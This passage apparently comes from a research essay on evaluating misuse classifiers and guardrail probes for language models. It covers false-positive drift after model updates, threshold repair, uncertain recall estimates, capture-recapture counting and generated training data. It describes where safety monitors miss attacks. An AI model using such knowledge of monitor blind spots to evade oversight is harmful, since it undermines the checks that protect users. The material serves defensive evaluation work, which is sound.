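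A probe's false-positive rate can change sharply while its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to an updated version of the monitored model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On 10 million harmless messages, that would mean about 1.5 million false alarms instead of 100,000. The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. In the cases where it changed a lot, AUC changed by no more than 0.0058.

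These faults are easier to repair than missing misuse labels. Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In a smaller test, Duan used unlabelled text to map the new activations back onto the old ones, which repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC, which is a lenient standard.

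Neither method measures recall on current attacks. A provider can run its old labelled attacks through the new model, but some may no longer work on it, and new ones may have replaced them. The provider therefore needs newly labelled attacks even if the probe is easy to repair.

### What can replace missing labels

Several standard remedies from malware research assume that someone can eventually establish the correct label. Arp and colleagues recommend checking a random sample, cleaning or modelling noisy labels, and waiting until labels stabilise. The table also includes two remedies based on the earlier malware experiments.

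| Security remedy | Why it often fails for misuse | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a stable label | No later verdict may arrive | Record the policy version and relabel when the policy changes |
| Check a random sample | Misuse is too rare for a small sample | Review more of the high-scoring unflagged messages and weight the results |
| Clean inconsistent labels | Labelling models can share the same mistake | Have people check some unanimous labels as well as disputed ones |
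| Take both classes from one source | Confirmed misuse in ordinary traffic is scarce | Generate matched harmful and harmless examples |
| Share the samples | Conversations are private | Let outside evaluators test the classifier with their own prompts |

Researchers should still follow Arp and colleagues' recommendation to keep examples with uncertain labels in the test set, because removing them makes the task easier. They can report results separately for clear and disputed cases, so that a provider can see whether a classifier fails on obvious misuse or on cases where reviewers also disagree.

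Reviewing high-scoring messages finds many more attacks than random sampling, but it still leaves recall uncertain. In the earlier example, suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged messages contains 300 of the 400 missed attacks. If reviewers read all of those 9,984 messages and a random 10,000 of the rest, they would find the 300 and about one more. Their estimate of recall would then range from about 41% to 67%. A random audit of 20,000 messages would find about eight missed attacks and give a range of 43% to 78%. The targeted review lowers the upper limit but hardly changes the lower one, because most of the low-scoring messages are still unread.

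A provider can also compare two ways of finding misuse. If a classifier finds $n_1$ confirmed cases, outside reports find $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the classifier finds 600 cases, people report 50, and 30 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 1,000 cases and the classifier's estimated recall is 60%. This method works only if reported cases are no more likely than others to trigger the classifier. If people mainly report blatant misuse, 45 of the 50 might appear in both lists. The estimated total would then fall to 667 cases, and recall would seem to be 90%.

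Generated examples, like those used to train Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, let developers train a classifier without waiting for real attackers. They are the closest substitute for taking harmless and malicious Android apps from the same store. The labels come from the instructions for writing each example, so nobody has to infer a real user's intent. However, the examples can still contain patterns specific to the generator, and they cannot include kinds of misuse that their designers did not think of. Developers therefore still need some confirmed cases from real traffic, and they should keep all cases from one operator on the same side of the train-test split.
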